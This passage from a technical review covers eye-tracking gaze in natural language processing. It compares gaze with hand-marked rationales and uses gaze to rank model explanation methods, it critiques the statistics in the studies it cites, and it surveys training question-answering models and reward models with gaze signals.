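Much of the difference between hand-marked spans and gaze comes from how many people each requires. One careful annotator can produce a usable span, and two or three can catch each other's mistakes, but gaze from one reader is usually too noisy to show which words mattered.

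### Difficulty

Gaze can help show how hard a question was, whereas a hand-marked answer such as "Ada Morley" looks the same whether it took five seconds to find or fifty. Brandl and colleagues found that people answered less accurately when they spent longer on the text, with correlations from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German.

They also measured how evenly people spread their gaze, using entropy:

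$$H = -\sum_w g_w \log_2 g_w$$

Here *g* is a word's gaze share. Entropy is 0 bits if a reader spends all their time on one word, and 3 bits if they spread it evenly over eight words. Higher entropy correlated with lower accuracy in Spanish (−0.41) and German (−0.49). This could be because people search more widely when they can't find the answer. But longer texts also allow higher entropy, so text length could explain part of the correlation.

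Researchers who already record whether people answer correctly and how long they take would learn much of this without an eye tracker. Gaze also shows where people have difficulty, which could help them find a confusing sentence or a badly worded question.

### Privacy

Eye movements differ consistently enough between people that researchers have proposed using them for identification, so removing names from gaze recordings may not make them anonymous. The recordings can also contain clues to how well someone knows a language or whether their mind was wandering, which participants may not expect to share.

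Webcam recordings are probably much harder to use for identification than laboratory recordings, but participants still have to give a website access to their camera, and some will refuse. WebQAmGaze's participants consented and reported their age and native language, and the dataset includes their raw eye-movement recordings. Highlighted words can reveal something about a person's opinions, especially on a subject like hate speech, but they contain far less personal information than gaze recordings.

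### Explaining why people disagree

Gaze may be most useful when people give different answers and nobody knows why. Hindennach, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Explaining Disagreement in Visual Question Answering Using Eye Tracking*, studied such disagreements over questions about images. They used recordings of 49 people, and three people answered each of the 3,990 questions.

One question was about the profession of a man in a picture. A person who looked mainly at his white collar answered "priest", and another who looked at a drum behind him answered "drummer". Similarly, people asked about the flavor of a dessert answered "chocolate" or "strawberry" depending on which part they had looked at.

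Such clear cases were uncommon. The three people each gave a different answer to 702 questions. Among these, Hindennach and colleagues found 45 cases in which at least two answers were reasonable and the people who gave them had looked at visibly different places. Many other disagreements came from synonyms or typing mistakes, which are unrelated to where people looked.

The researchers also tried to detect these cases automatically by measuring how much two people's gaze overlapped. One of their measures adds up the time that both people gave to each object:

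$$\text{overlap} = \sum_o \min(d_{o,1},\, d_{o,2})$$

Here *d* is the share of a person's viewing time spent on object *o*. An overlap of 1 means both people divided their time identically, and 0 means they looked at none of the same objects. The same measure would work for text, with words in place of objects. The two invented readers of "Ada Morley kept its lamp until 1946" have an overlap of 0.80.

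Low overlap alone did not reliably identify the clear cases, because people sometimes looked at different things and gave the same answer, and sometimes their answers differed for reasons other than where they looked. For question answering on text, researchers could start with the XQuAD questions that Ribeiro and colleagues found ambiguous and check whether people who gave different acceptable answers had looked at different sentences.

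Gaze might also help to show whether annotators disagree because they are sure of opposite judgments or because they are unsure. Alacam and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, report that eye movements offer useful signs of both. Highlighted words alone would not show whether an annotator had hesitated.

### Collecting both from the same people

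Brandl and colleagues conclude that gaze and marked rationales provide complementary information and suggest recording both for other tasks and languages. In their study, the gaze and the marks came from different people, so a mismatch could mean either that gaze was a poor guide to the words readers relied on or that annotators relied on different words.

To separate these explanations, researchers could track people's eyes while they answer a question, then ask them to mark the words they relied on. Each word would fall into one of four groups:

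| | Marked by the reader | Not marked by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Long look | Probably used | Confusing, checked and rejected, or used without the reader realizing |
| Short look or none | Used easily, or added in hindsight | Probably not used |

The most informative experiment would compare each reader's gaze with their own marks and with the marks of other people who gave the same answer. If the gaze matches the reader's own marks better, it contains information about how that person reached the answer. If it matches both equally well, it may only reflect which parts of the text most people find important, and a few annotators could supply that more cheaply. Hindennach and colleagues expect that people asked to explain their answers would point to the evidence they had looked at, and this experiment would test that for text.

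At least some participants should not know beforehand that they will be asked to mark words. People who expect to justify their answer may read more carefully and go back to find evidence, which would make their gaze resemble their marks more than it normally would.

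## Can gaze replace marked spans when model explanations are judged?

Webcam gaze can't yet replace marked spans for judging model explanations. In the most direct test, gaze and marked spans usually ranked explanation methods similarly. But the statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks, and judging by gaze favored attention in a model's first layer, which probably reveals little about how the model finds an answer.

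### Judging explanations by human rationales

Explanation methods often give different importance scores for the same model and answer. To choose between methods, researchers often rank them by how well their scores agree with human rationales, averaged over many questions.

Such a ranking measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that when an explanation looks odd, people can't tell whether the explanation method or the model failed. If a method highlights "granite" as the reason for the answer "Ada Morley", the method may be bad, or it may have correctly found that the model relied on "granite".

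A ranking by gaze has the same limitation. The practical question is whether it would match the ranking by marked spans.

### Five explanation methods

Brandl and colleagues tested this with five methods, three of which use attention weights. In each layer of a transformer, these weights set how much information from the other words goes into a word's new representation.

**First-layer attention** averages these weights in the bottom layer. A word scores high if the other words draw on it heavily.

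**Last-layer attention** does the same in the top layer. By then, the representation at the position of "lamp" already contains information from other words, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that "lamp" itself mattered.

**Attention rollout** is meant to correct for this by following the mixing through all the layers. Suppose the top layer of a two-layer model takes 60% of its information from the position of "Morley" and 40% from the position of "lamp". If the bottom layer built the "Morley" position from 70% "Morley" and the "lamp" position from 50% "Morley", the rollout score for "Morley" is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62.

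The other two methods start from the model's output. **Gradient × Input** measures how sensitive the output is to the numbers that represent each word, and multiplies each sensitivity by the number itself:

$$\text{score}(w)=\sum_i x_{w,i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{w,i}}$$

Here *x* stands for the numbers that represent word *w*, and *f* is the model's score for its answer. The formula would give each word's exact contribution if the model only added up weighted inputs. Real models are more complicated, so the formula gives an approximation.

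**Layer-wise relevance propagation** takes the model's score for its answer and passes it back down through the layers, dividing it up along the way:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

*R* is the relevance of a unit, and *z*ᵢⱼ is how much unit *i* contributed to unit *j* in the layer above. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received a contribution of 6 from "Morley" and 2 from "lamp", it passes 3 back to "Morley" and 1 to "lamp", so the total stays at 4. To keep the total stable in a transformer, Brandl and colleagues treat some parts of the attention and normalization steps as fixed when they compute the gradients. This doesn't change the model's answers.

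### What each method recovered

Brandl and colleagues used four multilingual encoders: mBERT, the smaller distil-mBERT, XLMR and the larger XLMR-L. An encoder processes the whole text at once. Here, it answers by picking out a stretch of the text instead of writing an answer.

The researchers trained each model separately in English, Spanish and German on 818 to 990 questions per language, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They tested the models on the texts that people had read in WebQAmGaze, and dropped the questions on which a model's answer overlapped too little with the marked one.

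As with gaze, they measured how well each method's scores separated the answer words from the rest, using ROC-AUC.

| Source of the scores | ROC-AUC against the marked answer |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | about 67% to 96% |
| First-layer attention, last-layer attention and rollout | mostly below 65% |
| Webcam gaze | 59% to 73% |

Relevance propagation has a large advantage in this comparison. The researchers trained the models to pick out these spans and kept only the questions that the models got at least roughly right. Relevance propagation traces the model's score for "Ada Morley" back through the network, so it could easily give high relevance to the words "Ada" and "Morley".

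A useless explanation could score even higher. A program that highlighted whatever answer the model gave would score 100% whenever the model was exactly right, while a method that correctly highlighted "kept its lamp" would score lower. But users already know the model's answer, and the highlight wouldn't show them why the model chose it.

So marked answers are a poor standard for judging explanations too. A gaze-based ranking of explanations could differ from one based on marked answers and still be better, if it differed because readers looked at supporting evidence.

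Dropping the questions the model answered wrongly also removes the cases in which developers most need an explanation. A method that looks good when the model is right might fail when the model is wrong, and testing it on the remaining questions could not reveal this with either gaze or marked answers.

### How similar were the rankings?

To rank the methods, Brandl and colleagues ordered the words of each text by a method's importance scores. They then compared how quickly the importance and the human evidence, either gaze or marked spans, accumulated. They ranked the five methods separately in 12 cases, one for each of the four models in each of the three languages.

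The rankings of explanation methods by gaze and by marked spans correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 cases. In those cases, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. In the span rankings, the two gradient-based methods generally placed above the three attention-based ones. The gaze rankings were less consistent, and first-layer attention tended to place higher in them. For XLMR-L, first-layer attention tended to come first in both rankings.

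Even a fairly high correlation can hide a disagreement about which method is best. Take these invented rankings:

| Method | Rank by marked spans | Rank by gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 3 |
| First-layer attention | 3 | 1 |
| Rollout | 4 | 4 |
| Last-layer attention | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.7, but the best method is relevance propagation by one standard and first-layer attention by the other.

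That choice matters because earlier research found gradient-based explanations, including this form of relevance propagation, to be more faithful. The span rankings fit that finding better than the gaze rankings. This is a reason not to assume that gaze identifies better explanations, though it doesn't make marked spans a test of faithfulness.

### How strong is a correlation of 0.52?

The significance of these correlations depends on how many points went into each, which Brandl and colleagues don't report. Five methods alone could not have made 0.52 significant. For five items without ties, the Spearman correlation is

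$$r_s = 1-\frac{\sum d^2}{20}$$

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Two random orderings of five items match perfectly once in 120 tries. In an exact two-sided test, a perfect match gives *p* = 0.017, but even a correlation of 0.9 gives only 0.083.

Using the standard approximation, a correlation of 0.52 is significant at the 0.05 level with 15 points but not with 14. Fifteen points would fit five methods with three seeds each. This is an inference from the numbers, but no other feature of the experiment is as obvious a source of 15 points.

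If it is right, the *p*-values are too small. The three seeds start from the same pretrained model and use the same texts and gaze recordings, so they don't provide three independent tests of each method. First-layer attention might hardly differ between seeds.

As an extreme example, suppose the rankings of five methods correlate at 0.6, which gives an exact *p*-value of 0.35. Entering each point three times leaves the correlation at 0.6 but lowers the *p*-value to about 0.02, even though the repeats add no information.

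The four models in each language also share one set of gaze recordings, so the nine significant results out of 12 aren't independent confirmations. The German set comes from only 19 people.

The broadly similar rankings across several models are still some evidence that gaze contains useful information, so the agreement may not be an accident. A better test would resample the texts and readers many times and count how often the same explanation method ranks best under both gaze and marked spans. It should also include more than five methods, because adding seeds doesn't make up for comparing so few.

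When reporting the rankings, Brandl and colleagues suggest that gaze could be an alternative to marked rationales for building large, cheap evaluation datasets. Their evidence better supports their more cautious overall conclusion that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace marked rationales.

### Gaze may favor explanations that spread importance evenly

The way Brandl and colleagues score agreement may also favor first-layer attention. They write that a score of 0.5 means the human and model importance scores are aligned, and that higher scores mean people gave more importance to the model's top words. The score is the area under a curve, and this description fits a curve with accumulated model importance on one axis and accumulated human evidence on the other.

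On this reading, the score depends on how concentrated the importance is, as well as on which words receive it. Imagine a four-word text in which the words get gaze shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the marked answer is the word with the most gaze. Three invented explanations would score as follows:

| Explanation | Importance of the four words | Score against gaze | Score against the marked answer |
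|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as gaze, equally spread out | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Same order as gaze, concentrated on one word | 0.84, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Opposite order, nearly even | 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

An explanation that ranks the words in exactly the wrong order scores better against gaze than one that ranks them in exactly the right order, because gaze is itself spread over the whole text. The same explanation comes last by a wide margin when the marked answer is used as the standard.

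If first-layer attention is spread more evenly than relevance propagation, that alone would give it an advantage when judged by gaze, whichever words it weighted most. Researchers could check this by comparing only how the words rank by importance, as ROC-AUC does for marked answers.

### What attention and gaze have in common

Other comparisons of models with gaze help explain why first-layer attention does well. In 2021, Hollenstein and Beinborn compared the time people spent looking at each word with two model measures, attention and a gradient-based measure. For the gradient measure, they hid one word at a time, had the model predict it, and added up how sensitive these predictions were to each of the other words. According to *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025), looking times correlated better with the gradient measure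 than with attention.

Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, object that people see the whole text once, while this model saw it many times with a different word missing each time. Some of the readers were also doing a task, such as judging a movie review, while the model was only filling in blanks.

In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) studied reading with a task. They used laboratory recordings of 12 native English speakers from the ZuCo dataset. The participants judged 400 sentences from movie reviews and searched 407 sentences from Wikipedia for a particular relation, such as where someone was born or worked.

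The researchers compared gaze with attention flow, a method related to rollout. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the top of the network. They also included word rarity and the E-Z Reader, a simulation of ordinary reading. Neither uses a transformer or any knowledge of the reader's task.

Both of these simple measures matched gaze better than any transformer did on the movie reviews, but BERT's attention flow matched it best on the Wikipedia sentences. Training BERT on the reader's task did not significantly change how well its attention flow matched gaze.

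The most revealing results come from 48 Wikipedia sentences that people had read both with a relation to look for and in ordinary reading. Gaze in the two conditions correlated at 0.72. This makes it possible to estimate how well each measure predicts the part of relation-search gaze that ordinary gaze doesn't already predict. The standard formula is the partial correlation:

$$r_{mt\cdot o}=\frac{r_{mt}-r_{mo}\,r_{to}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mo}^2)(1-r_{to}^2)}}$$

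Here *m* is the measure, *t* is gaze with the task and *o* is gaze in ordinary reading. The first two columns of numbers below come from the study, and the last is calculated from them with the formula.

| Measure | Ordinary gaze | Relation-search gaze | Relation-search gaze, controlling for ordinary gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
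| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| BERT last-layer attention | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| BERT last-layer attention after training on the task | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The correlation of 0.62 between BERT's attention and the gaze of people searching a sentence is weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems, because most of it comes from habits that people also have in ordinary reading. Controlling for ordinary gaze leaves 0.25, hardly better than the 0.21 of the E-Z Reader, which has no information about the search. The E-Z Reader probably still correlates because the recordings of ordinary gaze are noisy, so controlling for them doesn't remove everything that the two kinds of reading share.

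Last-layer attention agrees poorly with gaze overall, but training on the task raised its partial correlation from 0.05 to 0.18. It still had little in common with ordinary reading, and a ranking based on raw gaze would put it near the bottom and miss this improvement. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 48 sentences, but they suggest that researchers should judge explanations by how gaze changes when people have a question in mind.

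### Does looking where people look help a model?

The 2022 study also tested whether the words people looked at longest were useful to a model. The researchers gave a trained BERT the words of a sentence one at a time, from most to least important, and measured how quickly it became confident in the correct label. A good ordering should put the decisive words early, so that confidence rises quickly.

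The best orderings came from relevance propagation in two small networks trained from scratch. Their importance scores matched gaze only weakly to moderately.

Gaze did well when people were looking for relations, ranking just behind the two small networks. For movie reviews, it was no better than the E-Z Reader. So gaze can contain information about which words matter for a task, but the measures that match gaze best aren't necessarily the best at finding those words.

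In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) studied question answering directly by tracking the eyes of 23 native English speakers as they read movie plot summaries of about 200 to 250 words. Their main comparison used readers who could see the plot, the question and five possible answers together.

They compared this gaze with the attention of three kinds of models: LSTMs, which read words in order; CNNs, which combine neighboring words; and XLNet, a transformer from 2019. To measure how far apart human attention *H* and model attention *M* were, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

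$$D(H\,\|\,M)=\sum_w H(w)\log\frac{H(w)}{M(w)}$$

This measure is zero if a model divides its attention between the words exactly as people do, and grows as the model's attention diverges from theirs. Sood and colleagues trained nine models of each kind and counted how many of the nine answered correctly for each of 32 texts. A negative correlation below means that more models were right when their attention was closer to human gaze.

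| Model | Accuracy of the nine models' majority vote | Correlation between correct answers and divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

XLNet was the most accurate model, but it matched gaze less closely than the LSTMs did. A model can therefore answer well without matching human gaze closely.

The correlations within each kind of model are harder to interpret. The researchers chose 16 texts on which most LSTMs and CNNs had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded, then recorded eye movements for the two sets in separate studies with different readers. Differences between the studies could contribute to the strong correlations for LSTMs and CNNs. XLNet almost always answered correctly on these texts, so its number of correct answers hardly varied and was unlikely to correlate strongly with the eye movements.

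Sood and colleagues' result may also depend on how they measured attention. They used XLNet's last layer, and in other transformers last-layer attention often matches gaze poorly. In *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information*, Ikhwantri (2024) used the same movie-plot recordings along with ZuCo and got a different result. The thesis, which includes work published in 2023, compares LSTMs, CNNs and transformers on sentiment analysis, relation classification and question answering. It takes importance scores from attention, two kinds of gradient, and the effect of altering the input.

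In most combinations, the transformer's scores were the closest to gaze. Whether a closer match went with better performance depended on the task, model type and explanation method. So which model most resembles a person depends on how researchers calculate importance.

Wu and colleagues' 2024 study found a similar result for gradients. RoBERTa and the larger version of BERT were more accurate than the basic version of BERT at the readers' tasks, but agreed less with the readers' gaze. The models also didn't agree more with the most accurate participants.

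### The problem of long and rare words

The most serious objection to judging explanations by gaze is that a method may score well for favoring long and rare words, which slow readers down even when they don't help to answer the question. First-layer attention probably benefits from this. Zou and colleagues reported in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* that when transformers answered exam questions, attention in their early layers depended mainly on basic properties of words.

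One reply is that models match gaze better than word properties alone would predict. Mouratidi and Poesio predicted eye movements in ZuCo from word length, frequency, surprisal and whether a word was a content or function word. Adding BERT's attention or gradient scores significantly improved the predictions, in both ordinary reading and relation search. The models therefore capture something about reading that these properties miss, but it could be ordinary sentence structure, which affects readers whatever they are looking for.

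Another reply is that training affects how well gradient scores correlate with gaze. Wu and colleagues calculated these scores for models with random parameters, pretrained models, and models trained on the reader's task. The table shows the correlations for BERT and for the larger version of GPT-2, an early generative model.

| | Random parameters | Pretrained | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
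| BERT, movie reviews | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| BERT, relations | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 large, movie reviews | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 large, relations | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Most of the agreement appeared with pretraining, when the models learned about language in general. Training on the task added between 0.02 and 0.07. This supports gaze more than the 2022 result for attention flow, which didn't improve at all. But it suggests that a method's agreement with gaze depends far more on general language than on the question.

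Gaze's bias toward long words probably raises the scores of some explanation methods more than others, so it could change their ranking. The ranking would stay the same if the bias raised all scores equally.

Word length and gaze from ordinary reading would be useful baselines here, as they would be for recovering the answer. If either baseline ranked Brandl and colleagues' five methods in the same order as information-seeking gaze did, the search for an answer could have had little effect on the gaze ranking.

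### Newer generative models

Recent studies have extended these comparisons to generative models, which write text one word at a time. Most use gaze recorded during ordinary reading, and none of those described here tests question answering over a passage. All use small open models from 2024 or earlier, which are far behind today's best. The leading companies keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so outside researchers can't calculate attention or gradients for them.

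Mouratidi and Poesio's study comes closest to question answering, because half of their data is from people reading to find a relation. They compared BERT with Llama 3.1-8B, a generative model from 2024 with about 70 times as many parameters. They gave both models instructions like those the readers had received.

| Importance score | BERT, ordinary reading | BERT, relation search | Llama, ordinary reading | Llama, relation search |
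|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Averaging the attention weights in a single layer worked better for Llama. Its best layer reached a correlation of about 0.4 for ordinary reading, still well below BERT's 0.69.

Llama is a much more capable model than BERT, so this is further evidence that agreement with gaze is a poor guide to ability. Part of the gap may come from how the two models process text. BERT can use words on both sides of the one it is processing, as readers can when they go back, while Llama can use only that word and earlier ones. This also distorts Llama's attention scores, because early words have more chances to receive attention. Mouratidi and Poesio tried to correct for this in attention flow, but they suggest that the correction may have weakened the signal. The two models also differ greatly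 in size, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the gap.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, compared models' attention with readers' regressions, the backward jumps that are especially important when readers have a question. They used recordings of 52 people reading 148 sentences from science and technology articles. For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, versions also trained on images predicted the regressions slightly better than text-only versions, even though no model received images in the test. A pair based on Mistral showed no significant difference. The participants were reading normally, so the study can't show whether attention predicts the regressions of someone checking an answer.

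Another possible measure comes from Mamba, a type of language model that updates a running memory as it processes text. For each word, it calculates a step size that controls how much of the memory to replace. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues found that these step sizes helped predict how long people spent on each word, even after controlling for length, frequency and surprisal (*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, 2026). One of their datasets was the ordinary-reading half of OneStop.

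In the other half of OneStop, people read the same paragraphs with a question in mind, which provides the data for the missing experiment. Researchers could give a generative model each paragraph with and without the question, and test whether the change in its importance scores predicts the change in people's reading times. Much of the effect of long and rare words would cancel out, because those words are the same in both conditions. The same test could rank explanation methods by how well their scores respond to the question instead of how closely they resemble ordinary reading.

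## Does training a model on gaze make it answer better?

Training a model on gaze can make it answer better when it has only a few hundred questions to learn from. But other training signals help almost as much, including gaze from people reading unrelated newspaper articles. Models that have already learned from many questions gain much less.

### Learning to answer and to predict gaze

Malmaud and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on OneStop's paragraphs and questions to choose the right answer and predict each word's mean gaze share at the same time. They used gaze only during training, so at test time the model received the same paragraph, question and options as any other model.

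For each question, the model processes four inputs. Each contains the paragraph, the question and one of the four answer options. The model turns every word into a list of numbers, and does the same for a marker at the start that stands for the whole input. A small extra layer uses the marker's list to estimate the probability that the option is correct. The answer loss is small when the correct option gets a high probability:

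$$L_{QA}=-\log p(\text{correct option})$$

A second small layer turns the list for each word of the paragraph into a single score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The model averages these predicted shares over the four inputs, and the gaze loss compares the result with the readers' shares:

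$$L_{gaze}=-\sum_w g(w)\log \hat g(w)$$

Here *g* is the readers' mean gaze share for a word and *ĝ* is the model's prediction. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{QA}+\alpha\,L_{gaze}$$

For example, the three-word text "Morley kept lamp" might have reader shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the model predicts shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the gaze loss is 1.30 and the answer loss is 0.51. With α = 0.2, the total loss is 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.30 = 0.67.

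If the model then learns to predict the shares perfectly, the gaze loss falls to 1.03 and the total to 0.61, even though the answer is no better. The gaze loss can't reach zero because the readers spread their time over several words. Researchers hope that learning to predict gaze will also improve the answers, since both losses depend on the same lists of numbers.

Malmaud and colleagues split the 30 OneStop articles into 18 for training, six for choosing the settings, and six for testing. They rotated the articles so that each was in the test set once. Each round had roughly 580 question-paragraph pairs for training. They tried six values of α from 0 to 1, and values of 0.2 to 0.4 worked best most often.

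### Five things to predict

To find out whether information-seeking gaze was special, the researchers also trained models to predict four other things in its place:

- **Question similarity:** how closely RoBERTa's representation of each word matches its representation of the question. This needs no human data.
- **Gaze on unrelated text:** recordings of ten people reading newspaper articles from the Dundee corpus. The model alternated between answering OneStop questions and predicting gaze on these articles.
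- **Ordinary-reading gaze:** recordings of people who read the OneStop paragraphs without knowing the question.
- **Critical spans:** the hand-marked text needed for the answer.

They used a smaller and a larger version of RoBERTa, called Base and Large. They repeated the experiment with models that had first trained on the roughly 88,000 training questions in RACE, a collection of school exams. The table gives the percentage of OneStop questions that each model answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

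| Extra training signal | Base | Large | Base, after RACE | Large, after RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Question similarity | 54.7 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Gaze on unrelated text | 55.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| Ordinary-reading gaze | 54.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
| Critical spans | 54.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 86.5 |
| Information-seeking gaze | 57.1 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 88.0 |

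Information-seeking gaze came first in three of the four columns and a close second in the other, but its leads over the best alternative were not statistically significant. The test covers 972 question-paragraph pairs, so the 1.2-point lead in the first column amounts to about 12 pairs. Critical spans led the second column by two pairs.

The researchers also tested the models on RACE questions, which are quite different from OneStop's. A Large model trained only on OneStop got 42.9% right without an extra signal and 53.0% with information-seeking gaze. Question similarity did nearly as well, at 52.6%. For the Base model, question similarity did slightly better than gaze, at 41.2% compared with 41.1%.

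The best argument for information-seeking gaze is its consistency. Across the eight comparisons on the two sets of questions, it came first or tied for first six times and came second twice. No other signal was nearly as consistent. However, the comparisons share questions and gaze recordings, so they are far from independent.

### Gaze from people reading something else

The most surprising result is that the unrelated newspaper gaze worked nearly as well as information-seeking gaze in three of the four settings. It raised the Base model's accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 8.2 for information-seeking gaze. Gaze from people who had never seen the OneStop paragraphs or questions therefore produced about 85% of the gain. The proportion was similar for the Large model (87%) and for the Base model after RACE (88%), but only about a third for the Large model after RACE.

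These readers' gaze can't have shown the model where the answers were. If the model benefited mainly from being shown where the answers were, critical spans should also have easily beaten the unrelated gaze, because they mark the relevant text directly. Instead, critical spans did worse than the unrelated gaze in three of the four columns.

One possible explanation is that predicting gaze on any text keeps the model from fitting its few training questions too closely. To predict how long people look at "granite", the model has to keep track of how long, rare and surprising the word is. A model trained only on 580 question-paragraph pairs might lose some of this general knowledge of language and do worse on new questions.

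A less interesting explanation is that the models with an extra signal had more chances to succeed. Malmaud and colleagues say they trained a model for each value of α and kept the one that did best on the articles set aside for choosing settings. A model without an extra signal has no α to vary, so it may have had only one attempt per run.

That could matter a lot for the Large model. Large models of this kind sometimes learn nothing useful from a small training set and just guess. If 30% of attempts failed this way and scored 25%, while the rest scored 80%, a single attempt would average 63.5%, close to the 62.9% in the table. The best of five attempts would average about 80%, because at least one would almost always succeed. The five extra signals gave 78.2% to 80.7%.

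These failure rates are invented to show that the explanation could work, and some evidence counts against that explanation. If the extra signals made no difference, α = 0 should have won as often as 0.2 or 0.4, but the middle values won most often. Researchers could settle the question by giving the plain model the same number of random starts. They could also train a model to predict each word's share of randomly shuffled gaze. If shuffled gaze helped as much as real gaze, the benefit would not come from how people read.

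### A blurred version of the marked span

Malmaud and colleagues found that gaze did better than critical spans in nearly all of their comparisons. They suggest this is because the spans hide differences between annotators and don't show which words inside the span matter. But a simpler reason may be that the model never learned from a sharp version of the span.

To turn a span into a target for the model to predict, they gave each word inside it a value of 1 and every other word a 0. They write that they then normalized these values with softmax. They describe the result as a theoretical reader who looks equally at every word in the span and nowhere else.

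Softmax doesn't produce such a reader. It raises *e* to the power of each value, so a word inside the span gets a weight of *e* (about 2.72) and a word outside it gets a weight of 1, not 0. The paper doesn't report the resulting shares, but they are easy to calculate. For a 109-word paragraph with a 32-word span, the averages in OneStop, the share inside the span is

$$\frac{32e}{32e+77}\approx 0.53$$

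If the researchers applied softmax as they describe, they trained the model to put 47% of its attention outside the span. Dividing each value by the total instead would have kept all the target attention inside the span.

| | Share of weight inside the span |
|---|---|
| All words weighted equally | 29% |
| Softmax over ones and zeros | 53% |
| The reader described in the paper | 100% |

This makes the comparison between gaze and hand marking weaker than it looks, but it doesn't show that hand marking would have won with a sharper target. Real gaze is probably even more spread out, since the information seeker in the earlier example spent only 36% of the reading time on the span. Yet gaze did at least as well as the softmax version in most settings. Perhaps a spread-out target is easier for the model to learn from.

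Researchers could test this without new recordings by using the existing spans with 36%, 53%, 75% and 100% of the weight inside. If training on the 36% version worked as well as training on gaze, the finer detail in the gaze recordings would add little. If gaze still worked better, that would support the idea that differences between words within the span are useful.

### Other ways to add gaze

Malmaud's models only had to predict gaze, but researchers can also use gaze to change how a model processes text. In 2024, Zhang and Hollenstein used predicted gaze in masks that alter the attention of BERT and ALBERT during question answering. That year, Deng and colleagues reordered a model's word representations during fine-tuning to follow simulated eye movements. In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe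 Deng's method as part of a broader move toward using gaze after a model's initial training.

Both methods rely on programs that predict gaze from text, so they don't need an eye tracker for each new question. But the predictions can reflect only what the program learned from other people reading other texts. If it learned from ordinary reading, its predictions can't account for a particular reader's wanting to find out who kept the lamp.

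*From Human Reading to NLM Understanding* (Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training RoBERTa on gaze recorded while 12 people read an entire Agatha Christie novel. Because reading habits vary so much, the researchers trained separate models on each person's gaze instead of averaging across readers.

They tested the models on a range of language tasks. In the one closest to question answering, the model judges whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. When they trained the model first on gaze and then fully on each task, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on that task. Across the tasks, training on gaze generally preserved accuracy without clearly raising it, while the model's attention moved closer to the readers' gaze.

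When the second stage changed only the model's last few layers, its score on the same task fell sharply to 0.82. So the representations learned from gaze were not a good basis for recognizing answers by themselves, although freezing most of a model would probably lower its score even without gaze training.

These results are consistent with gaze helping mainly when task data is scarce, since the Wikipedia task has more than 100,000 training examples and OneStop has only a few hundred. The results also show that a model can become more similar to human readers without answering any better.

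Gaze may help more with judgments about language itself than with finding answers, which is a very different problem. In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) used gaze to help train language models and reported that the models got better at judging whether sentences are grammatical. This gain is plausible because people slow down or go back when something in a sentence is wrong.

### Gaze in reward models

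Recent work on text has moved from small encoders to the training of chatbots. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores possible responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people have said which one they prefer. For a preferred response *y*₁ and a rejected response *y*₂, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two responses and σ turns their difference into a probability. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

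*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models predicted gaze along with the text. A separate program estimated measures such as total fixation duration for each piece of the text, and a small network converted them into inputs the reward model could process. The researchers either placed these inputs before the text or added them to the word representations.

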